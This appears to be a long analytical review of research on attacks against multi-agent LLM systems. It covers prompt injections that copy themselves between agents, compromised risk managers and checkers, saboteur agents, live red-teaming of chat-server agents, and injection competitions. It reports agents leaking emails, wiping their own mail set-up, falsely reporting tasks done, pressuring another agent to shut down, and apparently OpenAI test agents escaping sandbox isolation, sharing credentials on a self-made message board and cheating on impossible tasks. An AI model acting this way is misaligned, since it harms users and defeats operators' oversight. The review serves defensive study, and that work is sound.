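Na and colleagues also tested a larger team running on GPT-4.1. Analysts report to two researchers, who argue for and against buying. A trader then proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final decision. Each role faced a different attack.

| Attack | Aimed at "sell" | Aimed at "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| False news for an analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions for an analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
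| A researcher told to argue for the attacker's choice | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| A trader told to do the opposite of what the analysis suggests | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Fake orders from management to the risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The attack on the risk manager almost always worked because this agent, which was responsible for safety, also made the final decision, and no other agent checked it. Controlling it was enough to override all the earlier analysis and debate. Corrupting much more of the input was far less effective. Even when 80% of the news articles were false, attacks aimed at "buy" succeeded only 30.6% of the time.

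Na and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the roles, because the attacks differed in method and in the access they needed. Anyone who can publish online might plant a false article, but the attack on the risk manager requires access to the system. The trader's low figures may mean that the risk manager blocked its bad proposals, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

The result also doesn't show that teams create this weakness. A single agent makes the final decision too, and Na and colleagues didn't send it the same fake orders. If it obeyed them just as readily, the team would be no more vulnerable to this attack than the single agent, but the extra agents would have added no protection.

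A changed decision isn't always costly. With a simulated portfolio of $100,000, the attack on the risk manager cost an average of $43 per attempt. A typical successful attack had no effect on the portfolio, because an order to buy does nothing when the money is already invested. Sustained attacks did more damage. Before any attack, the GPT-4.1 team that voted earned 12.3 percentage points more than someone who held the same assets. Daily false news or hidden instructions pushing it to buy wiped out nearly all of that advantage.

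### Four ways to check a link

*Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Kong, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an older paper, also compared team designs. It gave teams a travel-booking task in which a compromised assistant recommended a disguised link to a malicious website. The experiment used 11 kinds of disguise and repeated each 10 times. In all four designs, an honest auditor rated the risk of the chosen link at the end, and the attack succeeded if the auditor let the malicious link through.

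| Design | Who chooses the link that the auditor sees | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The compromised assistant | 83.0% |
| Review | The compromised assistant, after an expert's feedback | 93.6% |
| Debate | An honest expert, after hearing both sides | 59.1% |
| Vote | Three honest experts | 78.2% |

The contrast between review and debate suggests that it matters who makes the choice after a discussion. In the review design, the expert can criticise the link but the compromised assistant decides whether to listen, whereas in the debate an honest expert makes the choice. The comparison is uneven, though, because the debate and the vote also offered a safe link, which gave the attack an extra way to fail.

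The averages combine runs without a defence and runs with three different defences, and results varied widely among these. With no defence, the linear team let through only about half of the malicious links, while the vote let through 99.1%. The vote's figure fell to 34.5% with its most effective defence. All three voters ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they could easily make the same mistake.

Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the design. In the review team, attacks succeeded 93.6% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 51.4% with DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27.3% with Qwen-Plus. All three models are now old. Kong and colleagues also didn't test an agent working alone, so their results can help compare teams but can't show whether a team is safer than one agent.

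### Who reads and who decides

Differences in which agent reads the untrusted source and which agent decides last explain much of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies. In Wang and Mannby's test, delegation replaced a careful reader with a careless one, whose report was the only evidence the orchestrator received. The trading teams did not replace a careful reader, because attacks already steered the single GPT-4.1 agent 70% of the time.

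The trading teams are also a counterexample to the idea that a team is always as weak as its weakest agent. In the GPT-4.1 teams, the analysts ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model than the one that made the final decision in the star. These teams were harder to steer than the single agent, but they would have been at least as easy to steer if the weakest agent set the limit. They probably held up better because the attacker corrupted only one of the three analysts, and the other two still supplied uncorrupted reports. The single agent had the same information, but it read the corrupted text directly and made the decision itself. Wang and Mannby's rule seems to hold best when the weakest agent is the only one that sees the evidence.

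In another of their experiments, Wang and Mannby gave five strong models a report from an agent that an attacker had fooled. The models repeated the agent's mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original source, they could judge the evidence themselves and made no mistakes in 780 cases.

However, reading the source doesn't protect a final decision-maker that an attacker controls. The risk manager failed because of orders aimed directly at it, so better information from the analysts would not have helped. This kind of attack calls for a separate check after the decision, by something the same attack can't reach.

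In the payments example, using a cheap model for the invoice reader would therefore be a bad way to save money, since no other agent opens the invoice. A supplier checker that looks up the bank account in an independent source would reduce the damage from a forged invoice, but only if the payment sub-agent can't ignore its objection. These conclusions are inferred from separate experiments. None of them varied both the reader's quality and the final decision-maker's authority in the same system, so it is unknown how much a strong final check can make up for a weak reader.

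## Experiments on how one bad agent affects the others

A planted document first affects the agent that reads it. Its effect on the other agents depends on what the first agent passes on and what they do with it. Researchers have studied this by planting text designed to spread between agents, or by replacing a member of a team with an agent that lies or sabotages the work.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. If an attacker takes control of the invoice reader in the payment team, the attacker's text may turn up in the other agents' messages (spread), the team may put wrong details in the ledger (loss of accuracy), and the firm may pay the attacker (harm). One can happen without the others. For example, every agent could repeat a false account number that the bank then rejects, or the team could pay the attacker once while getting all its other work right.

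### Text that copies itself

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed in simulation that an injection could spread through a team of agents much like a computer virus. An agent that read the planted text repeated it in its output, which the next agent then read. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old models. Earlier in 2024, Gu and colleagues published *Agent Smith*. According to its title, a single image can jailbreak a million agents. That attack relied on an image and, by Lee and Tiwari's account, didn't copy itself as theirs did.

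In their main experiment, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on its output in turn. The researchers compared text that copied itself with an ordinary injection. When every agent could read the whole conversation, copying raised the success rate of scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the self-copying text still worked, though about 20% less often, while the ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent.

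Copying could also make an attack less effective. Stealing data required at least three agents with different tools to cooperate. In larger teams with a shared conversation, the ordinary injection was about 8% better at stealing data than the self-copying one, probably because having to repeat the text gave each agent more chances to make a mistake.

Attacks failed more often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but mostly because GPT-3.5 was the less capable model. GPT-4o ignored the planted text in 66% of the failed attacks against it. GPT-3.5 did so in only 9%, and was more likely to garble the text or do nothing. GPT-4o was better at recognising an attack, but also better at carrying one out once compromised.

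Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The malicious text reached all 10 agents in about 5 turns and all 50 in about 11. Reaching five times as many agents took only a little over twice as long because each newly infected agent could infect others. Growth slowed near the end, when most conversations were between agents that already carried the text.

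This spread depended on the agents' memory, because each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The planted text spread through the town only when it was also written to manipulate its importance rating. Otherwise, it died out after about three turns.

Like a disease, a self-copying text keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. Spread through a chain of agents depends even more on how well the models resist. If each of five agents in a chain obeys the text with probability 0.9, the text takes over the whole chain 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the agents use a newer model that obeys it with probability 0.3, this falls to 0.2%.

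Newer models resist known injections much better, as GPT-5.5's results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* showed, and text that the first agent ignores goes no further. But an attacker might still adapt a self-copying text to a current model. False statements may be the more lasting problem. Wang and Mannby found that false statements can fool a weak reader where commands fail, and an agent whose job is to report what it reads will pass them on without being told to.

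### False claims over several rounds

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested how false claims spread among newer models. Six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions. They worked in five rounds and read other agents' answers between rounds. A separate checker then judged the claims in each answer.

Jamshidi tested three attacks, in which one compromised agent inserted false claims, two compromised agents inserted matching false claims, or the checker leaned towards accepting false claims. Jamshidi then divided the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a ratio above 1 means the rate rose as the agents talked. The table gives the reported ratios for teams without a defence and the ratios calculated from the paper's round-by-round results.

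| Condition | Reported growth | False claims, first to last round | Growth from those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.6% to 0.6% | 1.00 |
| Two compromised agents | 1.12 | 7.1% to 11.2% | 1.58 |
| One compromised agent | 1.28 | 8.2% to 14.6% | 1.78 |
| Corrupted checker | 1.45 | 8.9% to 16.4% | 1.84 |

The two sets of ratios should match, but they don't. In both, errors grew under every attack and didn't grow without one, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Two compromised agents caused less growth than one, but they also inserted fewer false claims (2,185 versus 2,720), so this doesn't show that two are less dangerous.

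Corrupting the checker did the most damage. When agents were compromised, the others adopted false claims less often in the second round than in the first, but with a corrupted checker, adoption rose from 16.7% to 18.1%. The trading team's risk manager had a similar weakness, because in both cases the attacker controlled the part of the system meant to catch mistakes.

The size of the effect also depended on how the agents were connected. Under attack, errors grew by a factor of 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent read all the others' answers, and 1.45 in a network with hubs. The hubs here kept running and repeated false claims to many agents, whereas the experiments on network attack tolerance removed them.

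Accuracy under attack fell from 83.6% with three agents to 76.8% with 12. The jury theorem doesn't apply here, because the agents read one another's answers before the final vote. Mixing models didn't help much either. The mixed team was 81.2% accurate, almost exactly the average of the three single-model teams, and six copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better at 84.6%.

Growth in a team's errors from round to round doesn't show whether the team ends up worse than a single agent. In Jamshidi's comparison, 11.8% of the undefended team's claims were false, against 13.1% for a single agent, even though the team's errors had grown by a factor of 1.34. The single agent may not have faced the same attack, so this is only weak evidence that the team was better.

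The paper also reports a reproduction number, meant to be the average number of further false claims that each false claim leads to. It was above 1 for the hub network and below 1 for the ring, which suggests that false claims keep spreading in the hub network and die out in the ring. But Jamshidi calculates this number from a formula for how readily agents adopt each other's claims, based on confidence, disagreement and position in the network. It is therefore a model's prediction, whereas Lee and Tiwari counted infected agents.

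### One saboteur among three

Researchers were already inserting faulty agents into teams in 2024. Lee and Tiwari cite work by Huang and colleagues on how false information and errors can harm a team's performance. In a more recent example, *Agent Q-Mix*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose its own topology. In each round, every agent selects one of six ways to communicate, such as working alone, sending its answer to everyone or debating with one partner. The training rewards correct answers and penalises long conversations.

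In one experiment, researchers replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Agent Q-Mix lost 2.86 percentage points of accuracy, while three older designs lost 8.57 to 10. The test had only 70 questions, so Agent Q-Mix lost two questions and the others lost six or seven. A gap of four or five questions could easily be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues think their system, Agent Q-Mix, may learn to avoid connections that spread the bad agent's answers. The result fits this explanation, but it could also be that the system's honest agents were better at the questions and so had less trouble outvoting the bad one. Agent Q-Mix started at 92.9%, while the older designs started at 79% to 81%.

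The starting scores also allow a comparison with a single agent, which got 74.3% of the same questions right.

| System | No saboteur | One saboteur of three |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 74.3% | – |
| LLM-Debate | 78.6% | 70.0% |
| GPTSwarm | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| AutoGen | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent Q-Mix | 92.9% | 90.0% |

With a saboteur, the older teams did slightly worse than one honest agent. But if the saboteur replaced an agent working alone, accuracy would presumably fall close to zero, because no honest agent would be left. Whether the team counts as fragile therefore depends on whether it is compared with an honest agent or with one that the attacker might also have compromised.

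Both Jiang and colleagues and Jamshidi tested systems they had designed, as researchers who report robustness often do. Such researchers choose the attack and the competing systems, and may know much better how to get good results from their own system than from someone else's. Both studies are also limited by their reliance on quiz questions. A quiz question has a fixed answer that several agents can work out separately, so honest agents can outvote a liar. But in the payments example, only one agent may have read the invoice, so the others have no independent way to know the account number. A quiz also can't show whether a compromised agent would do something harmful while the rest of the team answers correctly.

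### Harmful actions by a compromised agent

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured harmful actions more directly in *TAMAS*. They built teams of four agents for education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and gave them simulated tools, some of them harmful. The benchmark has 300 attacks, 50 of each of six types. Some attacks come from the user or from planted content, while others change the instructions of agents in the team.

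The researchers ran the attacks with ten models in three designs from the AutoGen framework. One has an orchestrator, one has agents take turns in a fixed order, and one lets each agent choose who goes next. The table gives the average success rate across the ten models for four of the attacks, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who is next |
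|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The orchestrator roughly halved the success of planted instructions but made almost no difference against a compromised (Byzantine) agent, probably because planted instructions have to influence an honest agent, whereas a compromised agent can cause harm by itself. The benchmark gives compromised agents harmful tools, so some of the successes may only mean that an agent used those tools. The figures are evidence of harm within a simulation, but they don't show that the compromised agent changed what the others believed or did.

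Attack success varied much more between models than between designs, from 20% to 70% for the Byzantine agent. Nearly all the failed attacks were classified as cases where the system went along with the harmful task but didn't complete it, and refusals were rare. In one case, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious but still deleted them.

Colluding agents look surprisingly harmless in the table, partly because in several cases one colluder completed its harmful task but the other failed, which lowered the score. The paper's text gives a range of 2% to 16% for collusion, but its detailed results run from 0% to 34%.

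Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that coordination creates risks beyond those of single agents. Some risks do require more than one agent, since an agent working alone can't collude with another or contradict it. But the study has no single-agent comparison, so it can't show whether a team causes more harm overall than one agent with the same tools. The models tested are also old by now (they include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

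Comparing systems by accuracy can give the opposite result from comparing them by harm. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of being a saboteur, and a saboteur working alone gets every question wrong. The single agent in Jiang and colleagues' quiz would then average 0.9 × 74.3, or about 67%. The AutoGen team would have no saboteur 72.9% of the time and exactly one 24.3% of the time. Even if it got every question wrong with two or three saboteurs, it would average 0.729 × 81.4 + 0.243 × 71.4, or about 77%.

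By this measure, the team is more robust. But if any agent can make a payment on its own, as in the earlier five-agent example, the attacker has a 27% chance of getting a payment through, compared with 10% for the single agent.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The best-known figures for errors in agent teams come from Kim and colleagues, whose experiments had no attacker. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team under the same conditions, and found that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. The independent team pools its agents' outputs without checking them, while the centralised team has an orchestrator that reviews them. Agents in the decentralised team debate as equals, and the hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

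The first version of the paper, from 2025, attributed the larger figure to mistakes that reach the final output because no agent checks another's work. The final results don't contain 17 times as many errors, although this explanation sounds as if they do.

A later version of the paper separates two measures. The first is error amplification in the ordinary sense, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails 40% of tasks and a team fails 50%, the amplification is 1.25. The second, which the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 refer to, is the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The researchers estimated it from records of the agents' runs.

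The average success rates in the paper show how far apart the two measures are.

| Design | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Extra work from coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues report that the teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, while the averages in the table give 0.98 to 1.18. On either calculation, the teams failed at most modestly more often than the single agent, and the three teams whose members communicated did about as well as it did.

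The researchers also found that teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Communication caused other errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These made up 1.8% of the errors measured in the centralised team and 12.4% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated arrangement. This gives some support to the idea that extra connections cause trouble, but the effect is far smaller than a factor of 17.

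Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well each design would do. The first version used 180 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a design and a benchmark. On configurations held back for testing, it had an R² of 0.513, meaning it explained about half of the variation in performance. After the researchers added benchmarks for software engineering and command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260 configurations, the R² fell to 0.373.

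Most of that predictive power had little to do with coordination, since a simpler model that used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Error amplification had no clear effect of its own once the researchers controlled for the other measures. They also used a single amplification figure for each design across all benchmarks, so their analysis could hardly separate amplification from other differences between the designs.

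The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. Its title no longer refers to a "science of scaling", and its abstract omits the figures 17.2 and 4.4. It presents a single agent's performance as the most reliable guide to whether adding agents will help. Once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, more agents are unlikely to improve the results. This threshold predicted correctly in 15 of 16 combinations of models and benchmarks on the two added tests, but Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

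The abstract still includes one finding about error amplification, which is that its effect depends on how well the single agent already performs. In the detailed analysis, amplification was associated with worse results mainly where the single agent was strong. This finding held up when the researchers accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark, but not when they separately corrected for testing 19 possible effects at once.

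For security, the most useful part of this work is the comparison between teams that check their members' work and teams that don't. But an orchestrator that catches accidental errors may still miss a deliberate one written to look correct. If the attacker controls the orchestrator, the team loses that check, and Jamshidi's results with a corrupted checker suggest that this can be worse than having a malicious agent among the ordinary members.

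## Red-team studies of agents in live settings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose an attack in advance and repeated it under fixed conditions. Red-teamers can change their approach after every reply, as a real attacker would. In 2026, one group red-teamed six agents with working email accounts and servers. Public competitions have red-teamed agents on a much larger scale, but with simulated tools.

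### Six agents on a chat server

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran their agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory stored in text files, and unrestricted use of the command line. The agents could edit any of their files, including their standing instructions. They talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5 and two (Doug and Mira) on Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both.

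Every agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break the agents in any way they could think of. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. According to its security advice, agents aren't meant for several users, and untrusted people shouldn't be able to message them directly. The study's results come from a set-up that did not follow this advice.

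The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. Mira and Doug ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher.

Jarvis disclosed more sensitive data. The researchers had planted emails containing a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for the Social Security number but supplied the unredacted email when asked for the whole message. It seems to have responded to the wording of the request without checking what the reply would contain.

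Ash did the most damage while trying to help. A researcher told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually offered to reset its entire email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked the researcher to confirm but never asked its owner. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail but left the email on the provider's server. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox and had to reinstall the software by hand.

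In another test, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They did so for about an hour, designing a protocol for working together along the way, and then stopped on their own. Ash caused a longer-lasting problem by itself when the researcher asked it to keep checking a file that changed with every check. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete.

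These false or incomplete reports can make it harder for operators to notice and stop problems. An owner who read only Ash's messages would have thought the password was deleted and the monitoring job finished.

### What authority, urgency and persistence do

People are vulnerable to social engineering too, but an employee can often check who is asking by recognising a voice or walking over to a colleague's desk. A language model receives the sender's name only as more text. Shapira and colleagues say the agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable account of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

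One researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method.

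Part of this problem is easy to fix by putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. Better still, ordinary software could check the ID before the model sees the message. Both are harder if the agent also takes orders by email and on other services, because no single ID identifies the owner across all of them.

The researcher who obtained the 124 emails did so partly by making his request seem urgent. One of his own messages had gone missing because of a technical fault. He rejected the solutions Ash offered, accused it of a breach of privacy, and said that time was running out. He then asked for a list of all recent emails, saying it would be faster to search the list himself. By then, Ash had already apologised for the problem, and the request looked like a way to solve it.

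Persistence worked in a similar way after Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them objected and dismissed every remedy as inadequate. Ash offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its whole memory file. Ash's owner, who kept control only because he was watching, ended the pressure after more than an hour by telling Ash it could stay.

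An attacker can try again with little effort and can learn from each refusal what to change. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to the document in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash refused to follow these rules about half the time. The researcher reworded them after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, until Ash complied in every case. Ash removed people from the server and sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down.

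### Agents that refused, and agents that warned each other

Ash, the agent that obeyed the holiday rules, rejected more than 14 conventional injections. A researcher tried to get it to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, hiding them in encoded text and in a photograph of a corkboard. He also tried fake configuration commands and tags meant to signal special privileges. Ash decoded the hidden text, recognised an attempt to steal data, and refused. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, whatever justification the researcher gave. Jarvis, which had disclosed the bank details, refused to alter the stored emails when the same researcher claimed that the account number was wrong.

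The successful attacks mainly looked more ordinary than the failed ones. They used situations common in office life, such as a missing email, a hurt colleague or a list of server rules, while the failed ones used encoded commands and fake system tags, which resemble known attacks. This fits OpenAI's observation that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering.

The agents Doug and Mira provided the best evidence that a second agent can help resist an attack. A researcher asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to deal with their emails, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug saw that Mira had received the same request and warned that it was social engineering, and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future. Nobody had told them to share security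 warnings. But the researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

On another occasion, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking whoever was using the Discord account, who replied that they were still the owner. A real impostor would have said the same, so the check could not have exposed one. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as extra confirmation, although, in the terms He and Yu use for approval votes, the two voters shared one source.

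### What the sixteen cases can establish

On their project page, Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. These counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the testers chose what to attack and often kept rewording a request until it worked, and the paper doesn't record every failed attempt. Its stated aim was to show that serious vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, and one clear example of each is enough to show that. The results also can't be used to compare the two models, because one agent, Ash, appears in eight of the sixteen cases and the testers didn't try the same attacks on every agent.

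The cases are also weaker evidence about multi-agent systems than the setting suggests, because eight of the ten vulnerabilities needed only one agent, and a single agent could have demonstrated part of each of the other two.

| What happened | Smallest system that could show it |
|---|---|
| Obeyed strangers, disclosed emails, wiped the mail set-up, gave in to pressure, accepted a false owner | One agent that strangers can message |
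| Started background programs that never stop | One agent |
| Followed rules planted in a linked document | One agent |
| Kept another agent busy for an hour | Two agents |
| Passed the planted rules to another agent | Two agents |
| Took another agent's agreement as confirmation | Two agents |
| Warned another agent about a suspicious request | Two agents |

Shapira and colleagues argue that individual failures compound when agents interact. Their clearest evidence is that one agent, Ash, gave another, Jarvis, the link to the planted constitution without being told to, which could have let the attacker influence Jarvis too. But the paper doesn't report that Jarvis did anything harmful as a result. Wasting an hour of computing is a real harm, but a smaller one than handing over control of an agent.

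Having several people involved mattered more than having several agents. The worst failures happened because strangers could give orders to an agent that couldn't reliably tell them from its owner. The study didn't test a setup where only the owner could send messages, or one where a lone agent faced the same testers, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the number of agents. The controlled comparisons of single agents and teams address that question more directly.

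### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Public competitions are somewhat less realistic but allow far more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the largest. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as shopping or handling medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules over 62,000 times, with every model failing repeatedly.

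Dividing the competition's successful attacks by all attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%. The paper reports an average of 12.7%, mainly because it divides by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%.

Neither figure measures the chance that an attacker will hijack a deployed agent. The attempts include beginners' experiments and minor variations on failed ideas, and the successes include repeated uses of one good trick, which the prizes rewarded. The risk to a deployed agent also depends on how often it is attacked. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails a day and 5% of injections succeed. It would be hijacked about once every 200 days if one email in 10,000 contained an injection, and about every other day if one in 100 did. The damage from a hijacking depends on which tools the agent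 can use.

Attack success can also vary widely between tasks, which an average does not show. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants submitted attacking and defending programs for a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. In the organisers' baseline test, with 50 contests in each of 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and failed every time in three. To apply these results, an operator would need to know which scenarios resembled its own system.

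*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a second test, using 4,700 attacks selected because they had already worked in the competition. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries. This result applies to an attacker who has a library of proven attacks, and one starting from nothing would probably need many more tries.

### The 2026 competition

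*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal. The injection had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Concealment matters because users often read only that reply. In one scenario, an agent marks an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

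The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the 27.1% for indirect injections in 2025, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the new competition counted individual attempts and usually required concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the required conditions.

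Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, despite its low attack success rate of 0.5%. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It came from a single participant, so the attack success rate against a model can depend heavily on whether a few skilled people take part.

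Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess at both, but they may get more than one turn. The researchers who wore down Ash needed many turns.

Tests with human attackers may also underestimate the danger. OpenAI reports that its automated red-teaming model, GPT-Red, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios from the same arena, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

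### How well current models resist

The laboratories now publish results for repeated attempts, which reflect the risk from a determined attacker better than a single rate does. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with added safeguards).

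If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. It rose much more slowly, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and others took many attempts. Treating attempts as independent can therefore overstate how often a persistent attacker succeeds, though the single-attempt rate alone badly understates it.

More recent models resist attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query in the company's internal test, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI also trained the model against GPT-Red, which generated the test's attacks, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts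 was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and a person who could adapt to the new model might succeed more often.

The same document reports tests for mistakes like those of Ash and Jarvis, in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Under the default rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions, but it leaked data in 4.5% of the tests for data leaks, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training may therefore prevent destructive actions, such as wiping a mail set-up, more easily than leaks, such as emailing the wrong person.

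OpenAI also tested whether models would follow improper instructions from other agents. It gave them a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, where other agents had supposedly left instructions such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not indicate how often it would occur in ordinary use. Each run included only one real agent, and OpenAI notes that none of its measurements cover messages between agents working for the same user, although it had seen such messages in internal testing.

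## Incident reports and attack counts

The simulated message board in OpenAI's tests resembles a real one that agents inside OpenAI built between May and July 2026. Nobody had planned the real board, and the agents used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts from OpenAI and an independent review describe the incident in unusual detail.

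No outsider planted text for these agents or hijacked one of them, so the incident is weak evidence about how well groups of agents resist attackers. It is much better evidence about how behaviour spreads through a group of agents and how hard it is for operators to notice and stop it.

### How separate tests became one system

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for less. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, so by design this was a large collection of single agents.

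But the agents all installed software from the same package server, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login for it. During a training run on 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and over time their replies turned the server into a message board. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. The agents also got past the controls OpenAI relied on to isolate them from the internet. They used the board to share what they found, including credentials.

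In the payments example, a firm that runs ten separate agents on one shared drive also has a multi-agent system, even if it didn't mean to build one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead. This is a correlated failure with no attacker, since agents running on the same model met the same kind of obstacle and reacted in the same way.

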